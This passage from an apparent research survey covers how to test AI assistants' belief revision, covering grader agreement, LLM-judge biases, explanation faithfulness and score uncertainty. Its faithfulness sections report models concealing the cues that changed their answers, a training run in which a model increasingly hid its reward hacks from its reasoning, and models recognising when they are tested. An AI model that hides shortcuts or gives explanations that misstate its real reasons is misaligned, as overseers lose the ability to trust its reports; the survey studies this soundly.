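If the test maker has a dependency graph, a program can check the consequences. A language model first turns the explanation into a list of conclusions, such as "installer: 13 March", and the program compares each with the graph. This catches the mistake about the old boiler however confidently the assistant words it. The check can fail if the model extracts the wrong conclusion, for instance by turning "the visit on 9 March has to move" into a claim that the visit is on 9 March. The graph may also be missing an arrow, and it can't be used to check whether the assistant gave a good reason for preferring one source to another.

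### Correcting agreement for chance

Whichever method the test maker chooses, someone has to check the grader. The usual way is to have two graders mark the same answers and count how often they agree. Suppose they mark 100 explanations:

| | Second grader passes it | Second grader fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First grader passes it | 80 | 8 |
| First grader fails it | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But the first grader passes 88% of the explanations and the second 87%, so they would often agree even if they passed explanations at random at those rates. Both would pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, for a total of 78.1% after rounding. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieve:

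κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is low because the graders rarely agree on which explanations are bad. Of the 20 explanations that at least one grader failed, both failed only 5. If both had passed 43 and both had failed 42, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70.

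Chao and colleagues report that the judge in STALE agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 replies. People accepted 107 replies and rejected 133, so chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, and kappa is 0.92. The judge wrongly passed two replies and wrongly failed eight. Agreement was highest for direct questions, at 98.8% (kappa 0.97), and lowest for ordinary requests, at 91.3% (kappa 0.83).

These results are strong, but the grading task was easy. The judge received the facts and the reason one ruled out the other, and it only had to pass or fail each reply. A reply could pass without explaining the change. The 95.8% therefore supports the judge's verdicts on whether a system knows about a change, but it is weak evidence that a judge could grade a full explanation.

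*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* reports 85.8% agreement between two people who graded 556 replies from 0 to 4 on each of TANGLE's five dimensions. This figure needs careful reading because it counts scores within one point of each other as agreement. Two graders who picked scores at random would come that close 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores differ by at most one. The two people gave exactly the same score 59.1% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.71, so the average squared difference was 29% of what chance would produce.

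Human graders agreed least on cases where sources disagreed, with 80.5% of scores within one point, compared with 91.3% for cases with missing context. The diagnosis of the conflict was the hardest dimension to grade, because graders could reasonably differ on whether a reply had used the evidence to compare several explanations or had only stated a plausible one.

The total scores from TANGLE's two LLM judges had a correlation of 0.84 over 2,705 replies. Differences in strictness don't affect a correlation, so it would be 1 even if one judge always gave three points fewer than the other. It also doesn't show whether either judge agrees with people. In one case, a user who had repeatedly given up the same piano routine asked for a realistic way to keep improving. GPT-5.4 gave the reply 11 points out of 20, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 7. Both gave full marks for faithfulness to the notes.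 They differed most on the diagnosis, where GPT-5.4 gave two points and Opus gave none because the reply never explained why the routine kept failing.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

LLM judges do about as well as people when the criteria are specific. For *SLR-EVAL*, two people independently checked 28 answers against each answer's criteria, making 852 yes-or-no decisions each. They agreed on 89.6% of decisions (kappa 0.75). A single verdict from an LLM judge matched a person's on 89.9% (kappa 0.74).

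The benchmark's final score combines nine verdicts per criterion, three each from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The majority verdict matched 95.8% of the decisions on which two human graders agreed. This figure excludes the 89 decisions on which the graders disagreed, which were probably the hardest. In all 32 mismatches, the majority verdict denied credit that both graders gave, so the scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

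Results are worse for subjective qualities. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 judges on answers in Indian languages. For one set of 1,182 answers, three people and five of the judges rated each answer, so the researchers could compare the average correlation for every kind of pair:

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
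| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but much less with people. They seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging several judges moves the score towards the judges' standard, so adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Judges came much closer to people on the checkable requirements. The gap may be a different size in English or with newer models, since models are often weaker in Indian languages and the five judges included the original GPT-4.

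A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence, because a judge that gave every explanation 70 points would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing good explanations from bad ones. Tiwari had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.34) with the average scores of nine people, who agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.97). LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

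Even a good agreement figure can be misleading if it averages over easy and disputed cases. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, which resembles grading an assistant's reason for changing its mind. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that also works for several graders and ordered scales:

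| Messages | Share of messages | Among people | GPT-4 and the median person | One person and the median of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Ratings differ by two points or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

People agreed little about half of the messages, which the overall 0.69 doesn't show. It is also unfair to compare that figure with GPT-4's 0.75, because GPT-4 was compared with a median and people were compared with other individuals. A median is easier to agree with because it reduces the effect of individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, people came out slightly ahead overall. GPT-4 still led on the disputed messages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

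A stronger model isn't automatically a better judge of whether someone has given a good reason. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on all the messages, below GPT-4's 0.75. However, the researchers reused the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage.

### Length, order and family

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, which is a problem if the short explanation is right and the fluent one is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that when people rated two answers as equally good but the judge preferred one, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The expected rate would be 50% if length made no difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. Yes-or-no criteria also help because they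 give no credit for padding, but a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion by luck, which is another reason to deduct marks for contradictions. In *SLR-EVAL*, this deduction lowered one agent's score from 0.304 to 0.223.

When a judge has to choose the better of two answers, their order matters. Researchers test this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position both times. A judge choosing at random would do this in 50% of pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found rates of 24% for the best of four judges and 53% for the worst when they had to choose one of the two. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the rate for GPT-5.2 was 55.6% on one set of long texts.

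Other results look much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for each of 21 judges. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. But this measures only a net preference for one position. A judge that picked whichever answer came first in a quarter of pairs, and whichever came second in another quarter, would get a perfect score of zero even though half its verdicts depended on the order.

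The standard remedy for order bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes the bias, but a judge whose verdicts differ on half the pairs then picks a winner in only the other half. Grading each explanation separately against criteria avoids the problem.

Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a label is enough to sway a judge, so hiding the author's name removes one cue. The judge may still prefer a familiar style, so it is safer to use a judge from another family or to compare only answers from the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared only answers from GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 regrade a sample of 50 questions. The two judges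 agreed moderately and differed in how strictly they scored. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two simpler remedies: warning the judge about a specific bias or having it review its own verdict. Both rely on the same judge, so a test maker would still need human grades to check whether they worked.

### Which parts a grader can score reliably

For the nine-day notice, a judge should be able to grade most of the explanation reliably. The test maker knows both delivery times, their sources, the preferred figure and the new dates, so they can write a yes-or-no criterion for each and check the dates with a program. The judge can also grade the reason for preferring nine days here, because the criterion can state that the supplier replaced its own figure.

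The reason is much harder to grade when the supplier's email gives five days and the courier says nine, because an assistant could sensibly trust either. A judge can still check that the assistant attributes each figure to the right source and invents nothing. But people differ on how well it weighs the two sources, and a single grade would hide that. Several people should grade this part, and the results should include how far apart their grades are.

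The best evidence for yes-or-no criteria comes from software proposals, so a test of belief revision should measure how well its own judge agrees with people on each part of the explanation. The test should include enough bad explanations for kappa to be informative. The test maker can produce these by changing one detail in good explanations, such as the source of a claim or what happened to the old boiler. If the judge still passes the altered explanations, it is grading how they sound instead of checking their details.

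## Whether the explanation matches what changed the answer

Suppose the user forwards the supplier's nine-day notice and adds, "Are you sure about the 9th?" The assistant moves the installer to 13 March and says it did so because of the notice. The notice is a good reason for the change, so the explanation could get full marks for content. But the assistant might move a booking whenever a user questions it, and would then have moved this one without any notice. In that case, the explanation is wrong about why the assistant made the change.

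An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". Nobody can read that reasoning directly, so most tests only check whether the explanation names what made the system change or keep its answer, which a tester can find out by experiment. The result matters to the household because an assistant that changes its answers just because someone questions them will also move correct bookings.

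### Altering the cited reason, then an uncited one

For the boiler, the test goes like this:

1. Run the original conversation many times and count how often the assistant moves the visit.
2. Note the reason it cites, and list other things that could have mattered, such as the order of the messages, the label on a source, or the user's insistence.
3. Alter the cited reason and leave everything else alone. Here the notice gives five days instead of nine.
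4. Restore the notice and alter an uncited factor, for example by deleting "Are you sure about the 9th?"
5. Alter both.

Out of 30 runs of each version, the assistant might move the visit this often:

| | User asks "Are you sure?" | User doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice gives nine days | 29 | 5 |
| Notice gives five days | 27 | 1 |

Altering the notice lowers the rate by only 7 percentage points (from 29 runs to 27), while deleting the question lowers it by 80 (from 29 to 5). The explanation is unfaithful because it cites the notice. If the top row were 29 and 28 and the bottom row 2 and 1, the same explanation would be faithful.

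In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use this method with 30 responses per version. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves it by at most 15. A single run of each version would be weak evidence because the same model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

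An answer can be reasonable even when a factor missing from its explanation affected it. If the nine-day figure comes from a neighbour instead of the supplier, a sensible assistant may well keep the booking, but it should mention in its explanation who sent the figure. The order of items in a list usually shouldn't affect the answer, but it can. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's fame in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

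An explanation can also leave out the cause without naming a false one. In another of their cases, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 responses. So the model had followed its own knowledge of Wilson over the user's text, without mentioning the conflict.

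### How often models mention the cue that changed their answer

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with a planted cue. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the cue. In the best-known test, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

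*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and obtained 10,276 switched answers. Young graded the reasoning behind them in two ways. The stricter grader, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer. The looser grader accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to three LLM judges.

| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, stricter grader (%) | Acknowledged, looser grader (%) |
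| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

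The first row is closest to belief revision. The models switched to a wrong answer after reading that they had given it before, and by the stricter standard they acknowledged its influence in only about a third of cases. An assistant would make the same mistake if it kept the installer on 9 March because its notes contain that date, but gave a different reason.

The rates depend heavily on the grader. The expert cue has the second-lowest rate under one grader and the highest under the other, probably because a model can mention the expert without admitting that it relied on them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that grading by key phrases alone gives an overall rate of 74.4% on the same cases. Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale under the stricter grader. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost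 twice its 2025 rate, but this isn't good evidence that the model improved, because Young's cues were more explicit and the grading was different.

These rates may not apply to cues that point to the right answer. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The rates also leave out cases in which the cue changed nothing, so a model that credited every cue would score 100%. Karvonen and colleagues included such cases. They asked models without a separate reasoning phase to judge who was at fault in a personal dispute, added the user's own opinion to the prompt, and then asked the models to explain their answers. Qwen3-8B credited the user's opinion in 1% of the cases where it had changed the verdict. After training on explanations from the researchers' experiments, the model did so in 84% of those cases,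 but also in 82% of the cases where the opinion had agreed with its existing verdict. It had learned to credit the opinion whether or not the opinion had changed the verdict. A much larger Qwen model partly learned to tell the two kinds of case apart, crediting the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 31% of those where it had not.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. Young searched for key phrases and found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the cue. But the questions asked only for a choice of answer, and a short reply may leave out all reasons, including the cue.

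### Training can teach a model to leave things out

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. The model sometimes took reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. The share of these hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

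Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. A reader who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, these words stayed about as frequent throughout. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, although the comparison involves only one run of each kind.

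The same thing could happen with a rubric for explanations. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on a score that deducts marks for "I moved the visit because you questioned it". The assistant can raise its score by citing the notice instead, while still changing its answer whenever it is questioned. A test maker who wants honest explanations should therefore deduct marks for the bad decision and give credit for admitting its cause.

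### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the system will do in a changed case, a property called simulatability. A reader who believes the assistant moved the visit because of the nine-day notice will predict that it would keep the visit if the notice gave five days. The assistant in the first table would move it anyway, so the explanation misleads the reader.

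Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

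If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%, which is the share of their errors it eliminates. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contradicting that principle.

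Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit. Untrained models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help any of five predictors, and trained models' explanations misled the strongest predictors with confident but often wrong claims. The difference is probably due in large part to the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used short records with a fixed set of features, while Karvonen and colleagues used open-ended requests and selected surprising behaviour, which is harder to explain. A household's conversation with its assistant is also open-ended, but most of the assistant's behaviour in it isn't surprising.

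When the reader is a language model, it may ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave LLM readers only a task description and the names of the possible answers. On several datasets, the readers still predicted over 70% of another model's answers, and adding explanations usually changed little. When the researchers replaced the answers' names with neutral labels, the best "explanation" just revealed which label stood for which answer and contained nothing about how the model decides.

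*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells readers not to assume that the model will answer correctly, but this warning may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told readers to simulate the model, predictions generally got worse. They recommend including many cases in which the model is wrong, using several readers, and adding a baseline that only leaks the labels. For the boiler example, this means including cases where the assistant wrongly moves the visit, since a reader can predict the correct cases by working out the dates.

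*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human readers as well as LLM judges, which helps check whether LLM judges can stand in for people. Better wording does not make up for a lack of useful information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the evidence behind an answer as more fluent text improved prediction only very slightly.

### Objections to altered cases

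Altered cases can be unnatural. If the tester deletes the notice but leaves the user's "as you can see from the notice", the assistant may react to the missing document instead of the missing reason. Mayne and colleagues avoid invented edits by choosing similar cases from real data that differ in at most two features. But when two features differ, the tester can't trace the change in the answer to one of them. In the boiler example, the tester can change "nine" to "five" in several natural wordings of the notice and check that the result is the same in each. The tester should also keep the request for an explanation the same in every version, because asking for one can affect the answer.

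Sometimes any one of several reasons is enough to change the answer. Suppose the assistant moves the visit in 29 runs with both the notice and the question, in 28 with either one alone, and in 1 with neither. Starting with both and removing only one would suggest that neither matters, but removing both shows that each one does. An explanation that cites only the notice is therefore incomplete but not false.

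Two causes can also have a large effect only in combination. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code about 87% of the time when two of its variables were named "max" and "min". The error rate was 17% with only "min", 7% with only "max", and 3% with neither. An explanation that cited just one of the names would pass a test that removed only that name, so here too the tester needs all four versions.

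An unfaithful explanation can still help the user, so content and faithfulness should be scored separately. Even if the assistant moved the visit because of the question, the notice does mean that the boiler arrives on 12 March, and the household is better off knowing it. The faithfulness score is still needed because it indicates whether the household can rely on the assistant to do the same next time.

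### Evidence from inside the model

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether looking inside a model helps to find the real cause of its behaviour. They tried three tools that translate the model's activations (its internal activity while it processes text) into words or labelled features. They gave another model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually contained both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. For one tool, an LLM judge found an explicitly stated causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

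Such tools have helped researchers find behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the implanted idea stands out because it isn't in the prompt. In the boiler conversation, the notice and the user's question are both in the prompt, so finding traces of them inside the model is weak evidence of which one determined the answer. Attention has the same limitation, since a model can attend to the notice without acting on it.

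Changing something inside the model, as Shi did with the representation of a person's country, gives stronger evidence because it is an experiment. But if the answer doesn't change, the result is as hard to interpret as the results of Park and colleagues' attempts to block attention.

Internal evidence would be most valuable when the tester can't cleanly change the suspected cause, for example when testing whether an assistant flagged a conflict only because it suspected it was being tested. But in those cases nobody can check the tool's answer by experiment. The three tools failed on cases that can be checked, which is a reason not to rely on them for these.

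## Combining the scores and ruling out empty strategies

A complete test of the boiler example begins with one history. In the first session, the user gives the dispatch date, the five-day delivery time, the date of the gas inspection, the price and the budget. The assistant works out the arrival date and books the installer. After some unrelated sessions comes a final one, in three versions:

- **Replacement.** "The supplier says the boiler dispatched on 3 March will take nine days."
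- **Withdrawal.** "The supplier has taken back its delivery estimate and can't give a new one yet."
- **Control.** "The radiator I ordered will take nine days."

The tester asks for a plan for the week and checks whether the reply flags a conflict. In separate copies of the conversation, the tester then asks about each of the four conclusions:

| Conclusion | Replacement | Withdrawal | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
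| Boiler arrives | 12 March | Unknown | 8 March |
| Installer comes | 13 March or later | Can't confirm yet | 9 March |
| Old boiler off on 9 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the twelve answers should change and eight should stay. The system should flag only the replacement, because the withdrawal gives no second delivery time to contradict the first.

### Four empty strategies

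An empty strategy is a fixed habit that earns marks without comparing the old and new information. The table shows how four of them score. "Drop everything" means answering "I don't know" after any new message. "Trust the latest" means taking the last number of days mentioned as the boiler's delivery time. "Always announce" means telling the user that the last message contradicts an earlier one, but changing nothing.

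| Strategy | Flags replacement | Flags control | Kept, of 8 | Old answer given up, of 4 | New answer right, of 4 | Average of kept and given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | No | No | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Drop everything | No | No | 0 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Trust the latest | No | No | 6 | 2 | 2 | 62.5% |
| Always announce | Yes | Yes | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Correct assistant | Yes | No | 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

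Keeping every answer and dropping every answer both score 50%, because cases where the answer should stay and cases where it should change have equal weight. If each answer had equal weight instead, keeping everything would score 67% and dropping everything 33%. The tie also depends on counting any abandoned old answer as a change. If the test required the right new answer, dropping everything would average 25%, because "I don't know" is the right new answer only after the withdrawal.

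A system that just uses the latest figure would get all four conclusions right if the test had only the replacement version. It fails the control because it applies the radiator's nine days to the boiler, and it fails the withdrawal because it still uses five, the last number it read.

Real systems can come close to an empty strategy. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory set-ups on questions about things the user had never mentioned and on questions with a false premise. Mem0 declined to answer 99.3% of the first kind, so it would have ranked first on a test with only those questions. But it corrected only 14.6% of the false premises, the worst result, mostly because it declined to answer those questions too.

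Developers who test a change only on failures can miss the correct answers it breaks. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes a checking step for a company's memory product that repaired three wrong draft answers. When the company ran it on 58 answers that had been right, it broke 11.

### Four ways of combining the parts

Suppose two systems take 100 scenarios like this one. A system passes the flag part if it flags the replacement and not the control. Of the other two parts, it passes one if it gets every changed conclusion right and the other if it gets every kept conclusion right.

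| Parts passed | System X | System Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 35 | 50 |
| Flag and changed | 55 | 5 |
| Flag and kept | 0 | 10 |
| Changed and kept | 0 | 10 |
| Kept only | 10 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 5 |

X passes the flag part in 90% of scenarios, the changed part in 90% and the kept part in 45%. Y's rates are 65%, 65% and 90%. Which system is better depends on how the tester combines them:

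| Method | X | Y | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the parts | 75% | 73% | X |
| Product of the parts | 36% | 38% | Y |
| All parts must pass | 35% | 50% | Y |
| Changed part passed, given that the flag part was | 100% | 85% | X |

An average lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. A product is low whenever any part's score is low, but it is hard to interpret. It equals the share of scenarios with no mistakes only if mistakes on different parts are independent, and Y's mistakes tend to occur in the same scenarios.

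A score that requires all parts to pass has a clear meaning and gives zero to all four empty strategies. (BeliefTrack's any-failure rule is similarly strict about repeated runs.) But the all-parts score penalizes a missing flag as heavily as telling the household to run the old boiler during the gas inspection. The conditional rate helps locate a problem but is a poor overall score, since a system that flags one conflict in a hundred and handles that one well would get 100%.

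So a test should report a separate score for each part, along with how often a system passes every part if readers want a single number. Unlike a combined score, the separate scores show that X usually warns the user of a conflict but often discards good conclusions, while Y discards few good conclusions but often misses the conflict.

Published rankings also depend on how scores are combined. Chanhnourack compares two systems' reported results on LongMemEval's 500 questions. OMEGA beats Mastra's system by 95.4% to 94.87% when each category of question has equal weight, but loses by 466 correct answers to 468 when each question has equal weight. The choice of benchmark affects rankings even more. *EvalMem* (2026) compared seven memory systems on three benchmarks, and TiMem came first on two and fifth on the other.

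### Locating a failure

If the assistant leaves the installer on 9 March after the replacement, the tester can find out why with four checks:

| Check | Diagnosis if it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Is the nine-day figure in the system's memory? | Not stored |
| Was it in the text the model received with the question? | Not retrieved |
| Given both messages, does the model recognise the conflict? | Not noticed |
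| Having recognised it, does the model move the installer? | Noticed but not applied |

The tester's own search can cause a wrong diagnosis at the first check. When *EvalMem* searched the memories using only the question, it missed 29.8% of the facts known to be there, and would have counted each one as a storage fault. Also searching for the expected evidence, and using several search methods, cut the misses to 4.4%. Across the seven systems, *EvalMem* then found retrieval faults in 22.1% of questions on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and storage faults in 7.7%. In 6.5%, the model failed even with clean evidence.

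Long and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Of 300 sampled questions, 220 had evidence within reach but got a wrong answer, and only 21 had evidence out of reach. But "within reach" meant that one simple search tool could find the right session, regardless of what each system had retrieved. When the researchers gave the model the evidence directly, it answered 80–84% of the failed questions correctly. *EvalMem* would not count the questions it then got right as failures to use evidence, so much of the disagreement is about definitions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) did check whether three memory systems had retrieved what they needed, and found they had in 61–62% of their errors.

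One answer can also have several faults. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assigns each error to the first stage that failed, so the counts for the stages add up to the total number of errors, but later faults are hidden. *EvalMem* allows several labels per error. Neither method separates a conflict the model overlooked from one it noticed but didn't act on. The third check does, but asking about a conflict may help the model notice it, so the tester should also look for mentions of the conflict in the model's original reasoning.

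### How uncertain the scores are

The eight kept conclusions in a scenario share the same history. If the model misreads that history, it may get several of them wrong at once, so they carry less information than eight answers from eight different scenarios.

Suppose a system answers eight questions about kept conclusions in each of 100 scenarios. It gets all eight right in 60 scenarios, four in 20, and two in 20, for an overall score of 75%. If all 800 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 800) = 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 72% to 78%.

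Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that allows for answers in related groups, or clusters. When all clusters are the same size, it simplifies to

SE = √(Σ (m_c − m)²) / C,

where m_c is the score in scenario c, m is the overall score and C is the number of scenarios. Here the sum is 60 × 0.25² + 20 × 0.25² + 20 × 0.5² = 10, so the standard error is √10 / 100 = 3.2 points. The interval is 75% ± 1.96 × 3.2, or about 69% to 81%, twice as wide as before.

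Survey statisticians express this loss as the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. *GYROval* (2026) applies it to language models. In this example ρ is about 0.47 and the design effect is about 4.3, so the 800 answers carry as much information as roughly 190 independent ones. The effect can be larger in real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an extreme case, with 5,200 graded outputs from eight distinct prompts.

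The formula usually needs at least about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval*. The 73 conflicts that Zhang and colleagues planted came from only 11 tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual intervals are too narrow in small tests, with or without the correction for clusters. If a system passes all parts in 20 out of 20 scenarios, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend for independent results, runs from 84% to 100%. For more complicated scores, a tester can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The tester must resample whole scenarios, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

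Scores also vary between runs. Chanhnourack's best configuration got 479 of the 500 questions right in one run and 475 in the next, with eight verdicts changing. When the same judge graded the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed and the score became 478. A lead of one or two questions is therefore not evidence that one system is better. Averaging over several runs makes the score more reliable. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per question halve the score's variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so the tester needs more scenarios to reduce it.

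To compare two systems, the tester should give both the same scenarios and analyse the difference between their scores on each one, which removes some of the variation in difficulty. Even then, under Miller's fairly favourable assumptions, the tester needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. By the same formula, with 100 scenarios, the difference would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection.

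### When the test itself is at fault

A language model that writes test cases may leave clues in the wording. If every replacement message contains "actually" or "update", a system can flag the word without remembering the earlier session. A good safeguard is a second control that keeps the nine-day notice word for word but changes the first session to give nine days as well. A system that flags both versions is reacting to the notice alone. The wording of the question can also give away the answer. Long and colleagues' automatic check found such overlapping words in 6.8% of items, and in 2.8% after corrections. For TANGLE, *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* required that no single note give away the conclusion and that no one pattern of conflict dominate.

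Wrong gold answers are common enough to affect rankings. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that about 6.4% of LoCoMo's labels are wrong. When Yu and colleagues tested their smaller model on 314 LoCoMo questions, the judge marked about 100 answers wrong, but only 60 were real errors after people removed those caused by bad gold answers or the judge's mistakes. Checking only the questions that one's own system failed is unfair, because corrections can only raise its score. The tester should check a random sample, or every question that any system failed.

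A model may also have seen the test in training. This is harder to rule out because benchmarks reuse each other's material. *MemTrace* adapts an earlier benchmark, HaluMem, and *STALE* fills its histories with conversations from LongMemEval. Developers can also fit a system to a public test without training on it. Chanhnourack acknowledges that the company used all 500 questions while building its system, so its score of 479 doesn't show how the system would do on new ones. Newly generated cases help, as they do in closed worlds, but a system can still learn the format, for instance that a second delivery time always means a conflict. Xu and colleagues kept the hidden rules used in training out of their test, and a test of revision could likewise use whole kinds of dependency that were absent from training.

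Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted. A model that says nothing about a test may still have recognised it, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and real ones produced distinguishable internal states in all six models it studied.

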